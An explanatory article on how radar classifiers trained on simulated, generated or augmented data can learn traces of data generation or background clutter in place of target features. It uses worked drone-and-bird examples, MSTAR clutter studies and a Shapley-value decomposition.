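# Shortcut learning from synthetic and augmented training data in radar classifiers

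## Radar signatures, generated training data and shortcuts

A radar classifier is a program that assigns a class to an object based on the radio waves the object reflects. It may identify the type of a parked vehicle in an image taken from an aircraft, distinguish a small drone from a bird, or recognise that a person has fallen. Most current radar classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Recordings from a physical radar (measured data) are expensive and for some objects do not exist, so developers often train on synthetic data, which come from a physics simulator or a generative model, or on augmented data, which are altered copies of existing examples. The way these data are produced leaves traces in them. If a trace appears more often with one class than with another, a network can learn the trace instead of the object, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut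 learning. The network will then score well on data made the same way but may fail on data from a real radar.

### Range and speed

A radar transmits a radio wave and records the echo. The wave travels to the object and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time τ comes from a range of cτ/2 (O'Donnell, 2002, *Introduction to Radar Systems*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory lecture). A delay of 10 microseconds corresponds to a range of 1.5 km. The radar can separate two reflecting points if their ranges differ by at least c/2B, where B is its bandwidth, the spread of frequencies it transmits. For a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz, this limit is 12.5 cm, which is fine enough to divide a car into a few dozen slices.

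Speed comes from the Doppler effect. Suppose that an object approaches the radar at a radial speed v (the part of its velocity that lies along the line between the two). Each time it moves half a wavelength closer, the round trip shortens by a whole wavelength and the radar receives one extra wave cycle. The echo therefore arrives at a higher frequency than the radar transmitted, and the difference is

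f = 2v/λ

where λ is the wavelength. The factor of 2 arises because the effect acts once on the way out and once on the way back, as Purdue University's *The Doppler Effect*, a set of lecture notes, explains. A radar that transmits at 10 GHz has a wavelength of 3 cm, so a car that approaches at 30 m/s raises the frequency of the echo by 2 × 30 / 0.03 = 2,000 Hz. A receding car lowers it by the same amount. A car that crosses the line of sight at right angles produces no shift at all.

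The Doppler shift also lets a radar separate a moving object, such as a car, from clutter, the echoes from its surroundings. Clutter is often far stronger than the object's echo, but the ground stays still, so the two differ in frequency. A parked vehicle's echo does not differ from the ground's in this way, and its image always includes the ground around it.

### Radar images of vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces those images. The detail that a radar can resolve depends on the length of its antenna relative to the wavelength. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite that would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m at a wavelength of 5 cm. SAR instead uses a short antenna that sends out pulses as it moves along a flight path, and a processor combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had collected them. Each point on the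 ground has its own history of distance and Doppler shift as the radar passes, and the processor uses that history to locate the point in the image.

The resulting image looks little like a photograph. A vehicle appears mainly as a cluster of bright points called scattering centres. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) defines these as the dominant reflections from surfaces such as corners and flat plates. In a simulated image of a missile launcher in *Generation of SAR Image for Real-life Objects using General Purpose EM Simulators* (2011), the wheels form four bright spots, and a flat metal plate acts like four separate points near its corners. Other strong returns also involve the ground, because the wave can bounce from the soil to the side of the vehicle and back to the radar. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset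 with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), these bounces change with the roughness and composition of the ground. The vehicle's signature, the pattern that its echo forms in the data, therefore depends partly on the ground beneath it.

The vehicle casts a dark shadow where the beam does not reach. The shadow always falls on the side away from the radar, so its direction shows where the radar was. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) uses this inference to interpret images of a port. The rest of the picture is clutter. Rough surfaces scatter energy back and look bright, while calm water and other smooth surfaces reflect it away and look black, as NASA's guide to interpreting radar images explains. Speckle, a grain that covers the whole image, arises because each pixel mixes the echoes of many reflectors too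 small to resolve.

The radar's depression angle is how far below the horizontal it points, and its azimuth angle is the direction from which it views the vehicle, whether nose, flank, tail or anything between. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, warn that even fairly small changes in either angle may alter which scattering centres dominate. Images of the same vehicle then differ more from each other, and images of different vehicles become harder to separate.

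### Micro-Doppler and spectrograms

Many objects have parts that move differently from the body, such as spinning rotor blades, beating wings, or swinging arms and legs. Each part adds its own Doppler shift. Chen, Li and colleagues (2006) modeled these additional shifts mathematically in *Micro-Doppler effect in radar*. The shifts appear as sidebands around the frequency of the body's echo. On the 10 GHz radar above, a walker's torso moving at 1.5 m/s gives a shift of 100 Hz. A foot swinging forward at 4.5 m/s gives 300 Hz, then almost no shift while it rests on the ground.

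A spectrogram is a picture of how the frequencies in a radar echo change over time. To make one, a processor cuts the echo into short, overlapping stretches, computes the strength of each frequency in each stretch, and sets the results side by side. Time runs along one axis and frequency along the other, and brightness shows strength. A hovering drone produces a simple picture because its body is still and its rotors turn steadily. The recordings described in *μDopplerTag* (2026), made in an anechoic chamber (a room whose walls absorb radio waves), show narrow horizontal lines. When the drone moves, the Doppler shift of its body combines with that of its rotors, and the pattern moves up and down.

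A spectrogram contains physical information about the object. *Bistatic Micro-Doppler Analysis of a Vertical Takeoff and Landing (VTOL) Drone* (2025) concludes that the micro-Doppler signature can reveal the number, type and rotation speed of the propellers. Other information in the spectrogram depends more on the circumstances of the recording. For example, the signatures in *μDopplerTag* grow stronger as the drone comes closer, which doesn't help identify the drone.

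### What a classifier receives and returns

Automatic target recognition (ATR) assigns a class, such as a vehicle type, to an object that a sensor has detected. A full system first searches a large scene for possible targets, then rejects natural clutter that resembles a target, and finally classifies what remains. Shortcut learning from generated data mostly concerns the final step.

The input is an array of numbers, usually a spectrogram for micro-Doppler and a chip, a small cut-out around one object, for SAR. Much of a chip can be ground rather than the object. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) released a collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, in which each chip measures 128 by 128 pixels. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) reports that the median box around the vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels, about an eighth of the chip's area.

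The classifier outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, so it assigns a class even to a picture of bare grass.

Developers divide their labelled examples into a training set and a test set. During training, a procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its scores fit the labels of the training set. The test set stays out of this, and accuracy is the share of test examples that the network gets right. A figure for accuracy means little without chance accuracy, the score that guessing would reach: 10% for ten equally common classes and 2.5% for forty. An accuracy of 26% on forty classes is useless for most purposes, yet it is ten times chance, so the input must hold some information that predicts the class. (If one class is much commoner than the rest, always naming that class beats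 an even guess, and the baseline has to rise accordingly.)

Accuracy also hides which classes the network mixes up. A confusion matrix shows this, with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The recall for a class can be calculated from its row, as the share of its true members that the classifier labels correctly. A drone detector with 95% accuracy may have very low recall for drones if nearly everything in the test set is a bird.

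### Why measured data are scarce

A network needs examples of a vehicle from every side to learn to recognize it from every side, and each added imaging condition multiplies the number of examples. ATRNet-STAR, the largest public dataset of its kind, covers four depression angles, two frequency bands, four polarizations (combinations of the wave's orientation on sending and receiving) and five kinds of scene. One image per degree of azimuth for every combination would come to 57,600 images of each vehicle, or 2.3 million for all forty. The dataset took nearly two years to collect and contains 97,375 image chips; the published total of 194,324 counts each one twice, as Shaya points out. Two of the scenes contain only 11 of the 40 vehicles. Real vehicles also turn their turrets, open their doors and carry removable fuel tanks, so Camus and colleagues call a complete set of measurements infeasible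 in practice.

Besides cost, the difficulties Liu and colleagues list include the sensitivity of the data, privacy, and the need for experts to label images that an untrained person cannot read. By their count, more than half of the studies in SAR ATR still rely on MSTAR, a set of military vehicle images from the 1990s. An army can seldom obtain another country's newest vehicle to collect radar images of it. Other events are too rare or dangerous to record in large numbers. Researchers simulate falls by elderly people partly because they cannot record several thousand real ones.

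### Four ways of making training data

Physics simulation computes the echo from a three-dimensional model of the object. The simplest simulators treat the object as a set of moving points. *Classification Of Automotive Targets Using Inverse Synthetic Aperture Radar Images* (2021) places one scattering centre on each facet of a car, gives a point at range r and radial speed v a delay of 2r/c and a Doppler shift of 2v/λ, and sums over all the points to get the car's echo. Salsa, the simulator that Camus and colleagues use, instead follows rays as they strike the model and bounce between its surfaces and the ground. It produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. Part of that speed comes from computing each image from a single antenna position in the middle of the flight path, which leaves out effects that a real SAR picks up as it moves.

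For human motion, the model is a moving skeleton, often taken from motion capture. *DNN Transfer Learning from Diversified Micro-Doppler for Motion Classification* (2018) traces this approach to work from 2015 that used simulated signatures to classify measured ones, with a 1% difference in performance.

A generative model learns the statistical pattern of example signatures and produces new ones, without needing equations for radio waves. Many of the generative models in radar research are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces candidates and another learns to tell them from the examples. Training pushes the first network to produce candidates that the second cannot distinguish from the examples. The examples may themselves be synthetic. The GAN in *Synthesis of Through-Wall Micro-Doppler Signatures of Human Motions Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024)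 trained on simulated spectrograms with and without a wall, in order to add the effect of a wall to spectrograms that lack it. A GAN trained only on simulated examples cannot recover what the simulator left out. *Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2020) raises a similar objection to an early GAN that imitated a formula for walking, since the formula's tidy trajectories lack the richness of a measured signature. Developers can also use a GAN to make simulated images look more like measured ones, but this requires measured images.

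The easiest way to generate training data is to alter existing examples. A developer shifts a chip by a few pixels, mirrors it or adds noise, and keeps the label. Some alterations produce physically impossible images. For example, mirroring a chip can put the shadow on the side facing the radar, which no radar could record. Camus and colleagues randomly vary the resolution, background clutter, sensor noise and target position of their simulated images in every round of training. This method, called domain randomization, aims to vary the settings so widely that the classifier cannot rely on any one of them. For human motion, a developer can instead alter the skeleton and recompute the signature, so that each new signature still comes from a movement a body could make.

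The remaining method inserts a simulated target into a recorded background. The developer takes a measured image of empty ground, adds the computed echo of a vehicle and darkens the strip where its shadow should fall. The clutter is then real, but the bounces between vehicle and soil are computed for the ground modeled in the simulator, not the ground in the image.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark and then fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of real use. They place it in a series of rules, each of which passes one more test than the last:

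| The rule relies on | Training set | Test set from the same source | Test set from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative features | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting features | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut features | works | works | fails |
| Intended features | works | works | works |

Their example from medicine is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on its scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the token predicted the disease fairly well. Scans held back for testing came from the same hospitals and showed the same tokens, so an ordinary test could not expose the problem.

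Ordinary training favours any feature that separates the classes, whether or not the developer intended the classifier to use it. A classifier can therefore learn a shortcut when its training data contains an unintended feature of this kind, and more data of the same kind rarely removes that feature. In generated radar data, the counterpart of the metal token is a generation artefact, a trace left by the process that produced the data. In robotics, controllers trained in simulation often fail on real machines, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that these controllers have similarly adapted to specific details of the simulator.

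Ordinary receiver noise changes at random from one recording to the next, so it does not predict the class. It makes classification harder in both the test set and the field, and the test score reflects this difficulty. Noise becomes a shortcut only when its level or texture differs between classes, as it might if one class came from a simulator and another from a real receiver. Speckle also looks random, but NASA notes that it repeats if the recording conditions are identical, so two nearly identical recordings can share it.

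A shortcut is harder to distinguish from a plain mismatch between training data and field data. A classifier may rely on the vehicle, as intended, and still fail because the vehicle looks different in the field. Shaya trained networks on chips from some depression angles of ATRNet-STAR and tested them at others, with the same amount of training data each time. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Changes in the scattering centres with angle could explain this decline without a shortcut. However, the experiment does not rule out a shortcut, because the networks received whole chips and the look of the ground also changes with angle.

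A mismatch and a shortcut need different remedies. Images from the missing angle will repair a mismatch, but another hundred thousand images from the same simulator may only strengthen a shortcut. The usual measure is the synthetic-to-measured gap, the accuracy lost when a classifier trained on synthetic data is tested on measured data. Either problem can cause this loss, so the gap alone can't be used to tell which one is present. If the test data come from the same generator as the training data, a shortcut may cause no loss at all. When a classifier trained on simulated, machine-generated or altered radar data names the right class, does its answer depend on the physical difference between the objects or on traces of how the data were made, and which tests can separate the two?

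## How the way data were made can give away the class

The SAMPLE dataset, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, pairs about 1,300 measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated images made under matching conditions. The simulator modelled the ground as a uniform random rough surface, so *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) points out that the speckle and the brightness of the clutter differ noticeably from the measured images. Position could also distinguish the two sets, because the simulated vehicles sat exactly in the centre of the image and the measured ones did not. The makers of SAMPLE shifted the measured images to match. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that this alignment is difficult without a simulated partner for each measured image, which few developers have.

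Both traces distinguish simulated images from measured ones, but neither contains information about the type of vehicle. Whether a classifier can also use them to tell a tank from a truck depends on how the developer distributes simulated and measured images across the classes.

### From source to class

Let Y be the class of an object, S the source of the example (synthetic or measured) and A the value of an artefact, such as the texture of the ground. Suppose for now that the artefact depends only on the source, so that a simulated tank and a simulated truck stand on the same artificial ground. The probability of each artefact value within a class is then a weighted average over the two sources:

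P(A | Y) = P(A | synthetic) × P(synthetic | Y) + P(A | measured) × P(measured | Y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(A | synthetic) and P(A | measured) are the same for every class because they describe the simulator and the radar. P(synthetic | Y) is the share of class Y's samples that the developer took from the simulator. If this share is equal for all classes, the artefact has the same distribution in every class and cannot predict the class on its own. If the shares differ, the artefact predicts the class even though the two have no physical connection.

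For two equally common classes, the size of the effect depends on the difference between their synthetic shares, p and q. Suppose a classifier detects perfectly whether an example is synthetic and ignores the object. If it assigns every synthetic example to the class with the larger synthetic share and every real example to the other class, its accuracy is (1 + |p − q|)/2. When 80% of the drone examples and 30% of the bird examples come from a simulator, this classifier scores 75%. When all the drone examples and none of the bird examples do, it scores 100%.

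### Simulated drones and measured birds

Real artefacts are noisier than that, and a classifier can combine them with physical cues. Suppose a developer has many recordings of birds but none of drones, and so simulates the drones. The training set has equal numbers of birds and drones, and every example has two features. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One is a physical cue, such as the strength of the sidebands from rotor blades, with an average of 0 for birds and 1 for drones. The other is an artefact, such as the smoothness of the background noise, with an average of 0 in measured data and 3 in simulated data.

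For features like these, the best linear classifier weights each one by the distance between its class averages:

score = physical cue + 3 × artefact

Birds score 0 on average and drones score 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, so the threshold lies halfway, at 5. The standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, which puts each class average 5/3.16 = 1.58 standard deviations from the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, the classifier is therefore correct on 94.3% of test data made in the same way. Nearly all of this accuracy comes from the artefact. A classifier that used only the artefact would reach 93.3%, while one that used only the physical cue would reach 69.1%.

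In the field, a physical radar records every object, so drones now carry the "measured" artefact value too. The average drone score falls from 10 to 1, which is 4 points (1.26 standard deviations) below the threshold, and the classifier recognises only 10.3% of drones. Scores for birds do not change, and it still recognises 94.3% of them. A field trial with only birds would therefore not reveal the problem. With equal numbers of birds and drones, overall accuracy is 52.3%, whereas a classifier that used only the physical cue would still recognise 69.1% of each class.

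Mixing the sources within each class weakens the shortcut, but a partial mix leaves much of it in place. The table gives the best linear classifier on the same two features for each of three mixes.

| Simulated share of drones | Simulated share of birds | Accuracy on similar test data | Drones recognised in the field | Birds recognised in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 94.3% | 10.3% | 94.3% |
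| 75% | 25% | 75.5% | 36% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Across these three training sets, the test score falls as field performance improves, so a developer who compared them by their scores on similar test data would pick the one that performs worst in the field.

### When every example is synthetic

If the developer simulates the birds too, all the data have the same source, so the source can't predict the class. But a simulator can still leave different artefacts on different classes, because each class has its own 3D model with its own errors. *Leveraging Visual Language Model and Generative Diffusion Model* (2024) notes that developers often cannot find out the turret direction or barrel angle of a military vehicle. Suppose a developer models one tank with its turret facing forward and another with its turret turned. Turret angle then separates the two types in every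 simulated image, but not reliably in the field, where crews can point their turrets in any direction. The arithmetic is the same as for the drones and birds, with turret angle as the artefact.

A simulator can also exaggerate a real cue. Suppose simulated drones have much cleaner rotor sidebands than real ones, so that this cue separates drones from birds by 3 standard deviations in the simulator but only 1 in the field. A classifier that uses only this cue, with its threshold set 1.5 standard deviations above the bird mean, scores 93.3% on simulated test data. In the field, it correctly classifies 93.3% of birds but only 30.9% of drones.

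This is a mismatch, since the classifier uses the right feature but has its threshold in the wrong place. Testing on some measured drones would reveal this, and moving the threshold to 0.5 brings recall to 69.1% for both classes, the best the feature allows. Moving the threshold can't fix the classifier that relied on the artefact, because its score in the field is mostly random variation in the artefact. Even the best threshold gives only 56.3%.

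A simulator that uses one turret position and one kind of ground also leaves out variation that real vehicles have. Song, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Target Representation and Classification with Limited Data in Synthetic Aperture Radar Images*, report that simulated images of a target lie closer together than measured ones in a network's feature space (the internal coordinates in which the network places similar images near each other). A boundary that fits tightly around the simulated cluster will therefore exclude many measured images of the same vehicle. To avoid this, Song and colleagues recommend a classifier that gives the simulated class as large a region as possible while still performing well on the classes with measured data.

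How much simplification matters depends on the classes. *Leveraging Visual Language Model and Generative Diffusion Model* argues that a coarse 3D model is enough to tell a tank from an infantry vehicle or an anti-aircraft gun, since they differ in turret size and in whether they have a barrel. This is reasonable for differences that large, but the argument doesn't apply to two vehicles that differ only in details the coarse model omits.

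### Changing the synthetic share in steps

The clearest experiment on unequal shares comes from outside radar. *Synthetic Simplicity* (Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to separate two classes of images. A fraction α of the first class was real and the same fraction of the second was synthetic, with the rest of each class coming from the other source. At α = 1 the first class was entirely real and the second entirely synthetic, at α = 0 the reverse held, and at α = 0.5 both classes were half real and half synthetic. The number of training images per class stayed the same. By the formula above, a perfect detector of the source would score 90% on the training data at α = 0.9 and 50% at α = 0.5. The test set held equal numbers of real and synthetic images of each class, so knowing an image's source did not help predict its class there.

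They ran this design on two tasks. In one, a small convolutional network learned to tell handwritten 2s from 4s, with 6,000 training images per digit. In the other, ResNet-18, a deeper network, learned to tell standard heart ultrasound views showing two chambers from those showing four, with 400 training images per view. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produced the synthetic images for both tasks.

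The heart network trained on real two-chamber and synthetic four-chamber images did well on new images of those same two kinds. On synthetic two-chamber and real four-chamber images, its accuracy was nearly zero, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was classifying images by their source even when the anatomy indicated the other class. At α = 0 the pattern reversed. When the mix was close to even, accuracy hardly depended on α. Accuracy on the digits showed a similar trend but fell more gradually towards the extremes.

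Raja Babu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell more steeply for the heart images because the views are harder to tell apart than digits, so the network relies more on the easier cue. That may be right, but the two tasks also used different networks and generators and very different amounts of training data, any of which could have caused the steeper fall.

None of this evidence comes from radar. The formula for P(A | Y) holds for any sensor, so there is good reason to expect the same kind of failure in radar. Its strength would depend on how conspicuous the traces left by a radar simulator are compared with the physical cue.

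### What equal shares can and cannot fix

In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño (2026) kept the share of synthetic scans equal across four diagnostic classes by adding one or two GAN-made scans for every real one in each class. The study also prepared real and synthetic scans in the same way to remove traces of their origin. For example, it blanked the area outside the brain before resizing a scan, because resizing first would have smeared that area into the brain's edge and left a mark that could identify the source.

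On real test scans, the average accuracy of the three classifiers changed by at most about 1.1 percentage points. This fits the prediction that a source cue does no harm when it does not predict the class, but the support is weak because Noriega Cedeño did not train on unequal shares for comparison. The traces may also have been faint. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, correctly labelled scans as real or synthetic 57.7% of the time on the 899 images whose tumour type and viewing plane it had identified correctly. A source classifier, a model trained specifically to tell the two apart, might have done better.

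Even when each class has the same share of synthetic data, a classifier can learn a shortcut if a third variable is involved. For example, a developer might have 100 measured drones, 90 recorded at sea and 10 inland, and 100 measured birds, 10 recorded at sea and 90 inland. To stop the classifier from using the surroundings, the developer adds 80 synthetic drones inland and 80 synthetic birds at sea. Each class now has 90 examples in each setting, and 80 of its 180 examples are synthetic. Neither the setting nor the source predicts the class alone, but the two together do, because every synthetic inland example is a drone, while 90 of the 100 measured inland examples are birds.

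Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that this problem applies to ordinary images in general. If the real data have such an imbalance, adding synthetic data cannot remove the link between the class and the combination of setting and source. The real images stay the same, so anything that identifies them as real also exposes their original imbalance.

Qraitem and colleagues train the network in two stages, first on a balanced set of synthetic images and then on the real images alone. Each stage uses only one source, so the network cannot use the source to tell the classes apart. On three image datasets, this method raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by up to 20% compared with earlier methods. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage can reintroduce the bias in the real data, so they combine that stage with other corrections.

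Arnold, Moore and Zelnio (2018), in *Blending synthetic and measured data using transfer learning*, had already split training on synthetic and measured SAR images into separate stages. They trained a network on synthetic images of vehicles until it was almost perfect, then switched to the corresponding measured images and let only the first layer change. This layer was meant to translate measured images into a form that the rest of the network could use. Freezing the later layers matters if some class has no measured examples, like the drones in the worked example. The second stage would then contain only birds, and if every layer could change, the network could lose its ability to recognise drones.

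### Why training favours the easier cue

In the worked example, using the artefact is not a mistake by the standard of the training data, because a classifier that ignored it would score 25 percentage points lower on similar test data. The handwritten digits are a more telling case, since a small network can separate 2s from 4s almost perfectly by shape, yet it still relied on the source. Raja Babu and colleagues call this simplicity bias, a network's tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature and disregard the others. They cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues.

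Part of the explanation is how training adjusts weights. Each example changes them in proportion to the classifier's error on it, which is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. This error starts at 50% for every example. In a linear classifier for the drones and birds, the artefact's weight at first grows three times as fast as the physical cue's, because the classes are three times as far apart on the artefact. Once the classifier makes full use of the artefact, it gives a typical simulated drone a 99% probability of being a drone. Its error on that example is then about a forty-fifth of what it was, so the classifier learns proportionally less from it about any other cue.

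A deep network may also neglect the target's physical features because background texture is easier to learn. Texture is present in every small patch of an image, so the first layers can detect it directly. The spacing of rotor lines or the arrangement of scattering centres extends over a larger area, and the network has to build a detector for it from simpler features. If using the texture has already removed most of the training error, little error is left to drive the learning of that detector. A person may not be able to see the texture at all, even when the network learns it easily.

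How much a classifier relies on an artefact depends on how strongly the artefact separates the classes compared with the physical cue. If the two separations in the worked example were swapped, so that the physical cue separated the classes by 3 standard deviations and the artefact by 1, the classifier would still score 94.3% on similar test data, but in the field it would recognise 89.7% of drones instead of 10.3%. The artefact would still be perfectly tied to the source, but it would do little damage because the physical cue would outweigh it. Domain randomization aims for the same result by weakening the artefact. Classes with nearly identical signatures are the most vulnerable because their physical cue is weak.

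### Radar tests with unequal shares

The closest radar counterpart to the drones and birds example is an experiment in *Zero-Shot SAR Target Recognition Based on a Conditional Generative Network* (2024). Its training set contained measured SAMPLE images of seven vehicle types but only simulated images of the other three: the BMP2 infantry vehicle, the BTR70 troop carrier and the T72 tank. The test used measured images of all ten. Three standard networks classified almost every vehicle of the three simulated types as one of the seven measured types. Two other networks, one trained with a method designed for simulated SAMPLE images, recognised at most 45% of the vehicles of those three types.

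Networks could learn from the simulated images. In a separate test on the same three types, two of the standard networks trained only on simulated images and averaged above 97% on measured ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing among three types is easier than choosing among ten. The direction of the errors is better evidence that the source played a part. Almost none of the misclassified T72s were labelled as BMP2s or BTR70s, the other two types represented only by simulated images in training. If the source had played no part, some should have been. A cleaner test would simulate all ten types, which would keep the ten-way choice but remove the link between source and class.

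*Zero-Shot SAR Target Recognition Based on a Conditional Generative Network* attributes the failure to the statistical differences between simulated and measured images and to the dominance of measured images in the training set. Its method replaces the simulated examples with generated features that are closer to measured data. Average recognition of the three types rose above 70%, while recognition of the other seven fell slightly. This result would be expected if the difference between the sources had been misleading the networks. *Bias-Awareness for Zero-Shot Learning the Seen and Unseen* (2020) describes the same problem with ordinary images, where classifiers that learned some classes only from generated features favoured the classes with real examples.

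This experiment covers only the extreme case, in which each class is either wholly simulated or wholly measured. Raja Babu and colleagues changed the synthetic share of each class in steps, but no published radar study appears to have done the same. How much imbalance a radar classifier can tolerate is therefore still unknown.

An extreme imbalance does not always produce a shortcut. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (Camus, Louvigné and colleagues, 2024) trained two networks to find vehicles in large SAR scenes. Every vehicle in the training data was simulated and every background was measured, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for signs that something had been pasted in. The team checked for this in two ways, using average precision, a score out of 100% that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it raises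 false alarms.

The first test used mosaics of measured images in which each vehicle remained in its original clutter, with nothing pasted. Average precision was 98.3% for one detector and 85.1% for the other, compared with 83.4% and 88.1% on pasted simulated vehicles. In the second test, a simulated house and a simulated tree were pasted into measured scenes by the same procedure as the vehicles. Low average precision is the good result here, because a detector that responded to pasting would have marked these objects as vehicles. The detectors scored 9.8% and 7.9%, and their few detections fell on bright points of the house.

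The mosaics were easier than the pasted scenes because they contained no buildings or trees to cause false alarms, so the high scores on them could hide some loss in performance. The house and tree show that traces of pasting are not enough to trigger a detection, but such traces could still raise the score of something that already looks like a vehicle. Even so, the two checks together make it unlikely that the detector depends strongly on pasting.

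Camus and colleagues used several training measures that would discourage such a shortcut. They used domain randomization, removed half of each vehicle's brightest points, and applied adversarial training, which makes small changes to the images to mislead the network. Without a detector trained on the same scenes but lacking these measures, we cannot tell whether they prevented a shortcut or whether none would have formed.

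## Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

The shortcut that radar researchers have measured most thoroughly occurs in data recorded by a real radar rather than a simulator. Networks trained on MSTAR, the military vehicle images from the 1990s, can often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. The ground works like the artefact in the drones and birds example because it differs between the classes for reasons unrelated to the vehicles, and it differs in the same way in the training and test sets.

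### Ten vehicles on grass

MSTAR's standard test covers ten vehicle types: the T62 and T72 tanks, four armoured carriers (BMP2, BTR60, BTR70 and BRDM2), the 2S1 and ZSU-23/4 guns, a ZIL131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. Networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and are tested on 3,203 taken at 15°. Deep networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* lists 587 test images of the BMP2, so a classifier that always chose that type would score 18%, compared with 10% for guessing uniformly at random.

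The two sets differ little apart from those 2° of depression. Eight of the ten types are represented by a single vehicle, and the BMP2 and T72 by three each. Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from one location. The most likely explanation for the shortcut is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of grass while the radar recorded both sets, but Shaya points out that the collection details that could confirm this are not public.

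Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put numbers on one part of the difference. They calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio of each image, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

signal-to-clutter ratio = 20 log₁₀(average vehicle pixel / average clutter pixel)

In the training set, this ratio ranges from 9.3 decibels for the BTR70 to 16.7 decibels for the ZSU-23/4. In the test set, every type's ratio is within 0.7 decibels of its training value, and the ranking of the ten types is the same. The texture of the ground may differ too, since the height, density and water content of grass all affect its echo.

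### Blacking out parts of the test images

Researchers noticed this problem before deep learning was used in the field. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR because the training and test images shared the same clutter. Shaya, who recounts this history, says they also warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it scored over 40%. The same year, Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most raise the score of the chosen class, to examine a network with 97.6% accuracy. For six of the ten vehicle types, the highlighted parts were clutter.

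In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues took a network that scored 98% and blacked out parts of the test images. Accuracy fell to 27% when they hid the vehicle, and to 33% when they hid the clutter but left the vehicle and its shadow in place.

The averages hide large differences between vehicles. The network recognised 99% of ZSU-23/4s but only 6% of BTR70s from the vehicle alone. It recognised 70% of BTR70s from the clutter alone, but none of the T62s, T72s or D7s. It also recognised 97% of ZIL131 trucks from their clutter, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may choose the ZIL131 whenever it is uncertain, which would give that class a high recall on almost any damaged image.

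This kind of test removes the clutter but also makes the image unfamiliar, because the network had only seen vehicles surrounded by grass, never on a black field. The fall to 33% could come from the loss of useful clutter, the unfamiliar black area, or both. Clutter can also hold real information about the vehicle, because waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can appear outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni and colleagues mention this possibility.

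By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) produced heatmaps for an MSTAR network and concluded that clutter played no role in its decisions. A network can ignore clutter, because the vehicle alone is enough to identify these ten types. But Heiligers and Huizing had found heavy reliance on clutter with one of the same heatmap methods, so the result probably doesn't carry over from one network to another. A heatmap also shows only where a network is sensitive, which is weaker evidence than its accuracy after the clutter is removed.

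### Dividing the score between vehicle, shadow and ground

The effect of hiding a region depends on what else is visible. If the vehicle and the clutter are each enough to identify a BTR70, the network can still identify it when either one is hidden, so a test that hides one region at a time would suggest that neither matters. Li and colleagues address this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They use it to divide the network's score for the correct class among three regions of the image.

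Let v(R) be that score when only the regions in the set R are visible and faint random noise replaces the rest. The Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i added) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R that leaves out region i, |R| is the number of regions in the set, and n is the total number of regions. Each term is the amount that region i adds to a set, and the factorials average these amounts over every order in which the regions could appear. With three regions, the clutter's value is

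φ(clutter) = ⅓ [v(clutter) − v(nothing)] + ⅙ [v(clutter, vehicle) − v(vehicle)] + ⅙ [v(clutter, shadow) − v(shadow)] + ⅓ [v(everything) − v(vehicle, shadow)]

Suppose that the score is 0 for an image of pure noise, 2 for the clutter alone, 4 for the vehicle alone and 8 for both, and that the shadow never changes it. The clutter adds 2 when it comes first and 4 when it comes after the vehicle, so its value is 3. The vehicle adds 4 or 6, so its value is 5. The two values sum to the full score of 8, and the clutter's share is 3/8, or 37.5%. (A region can also have a negative value, so Li and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute values.)

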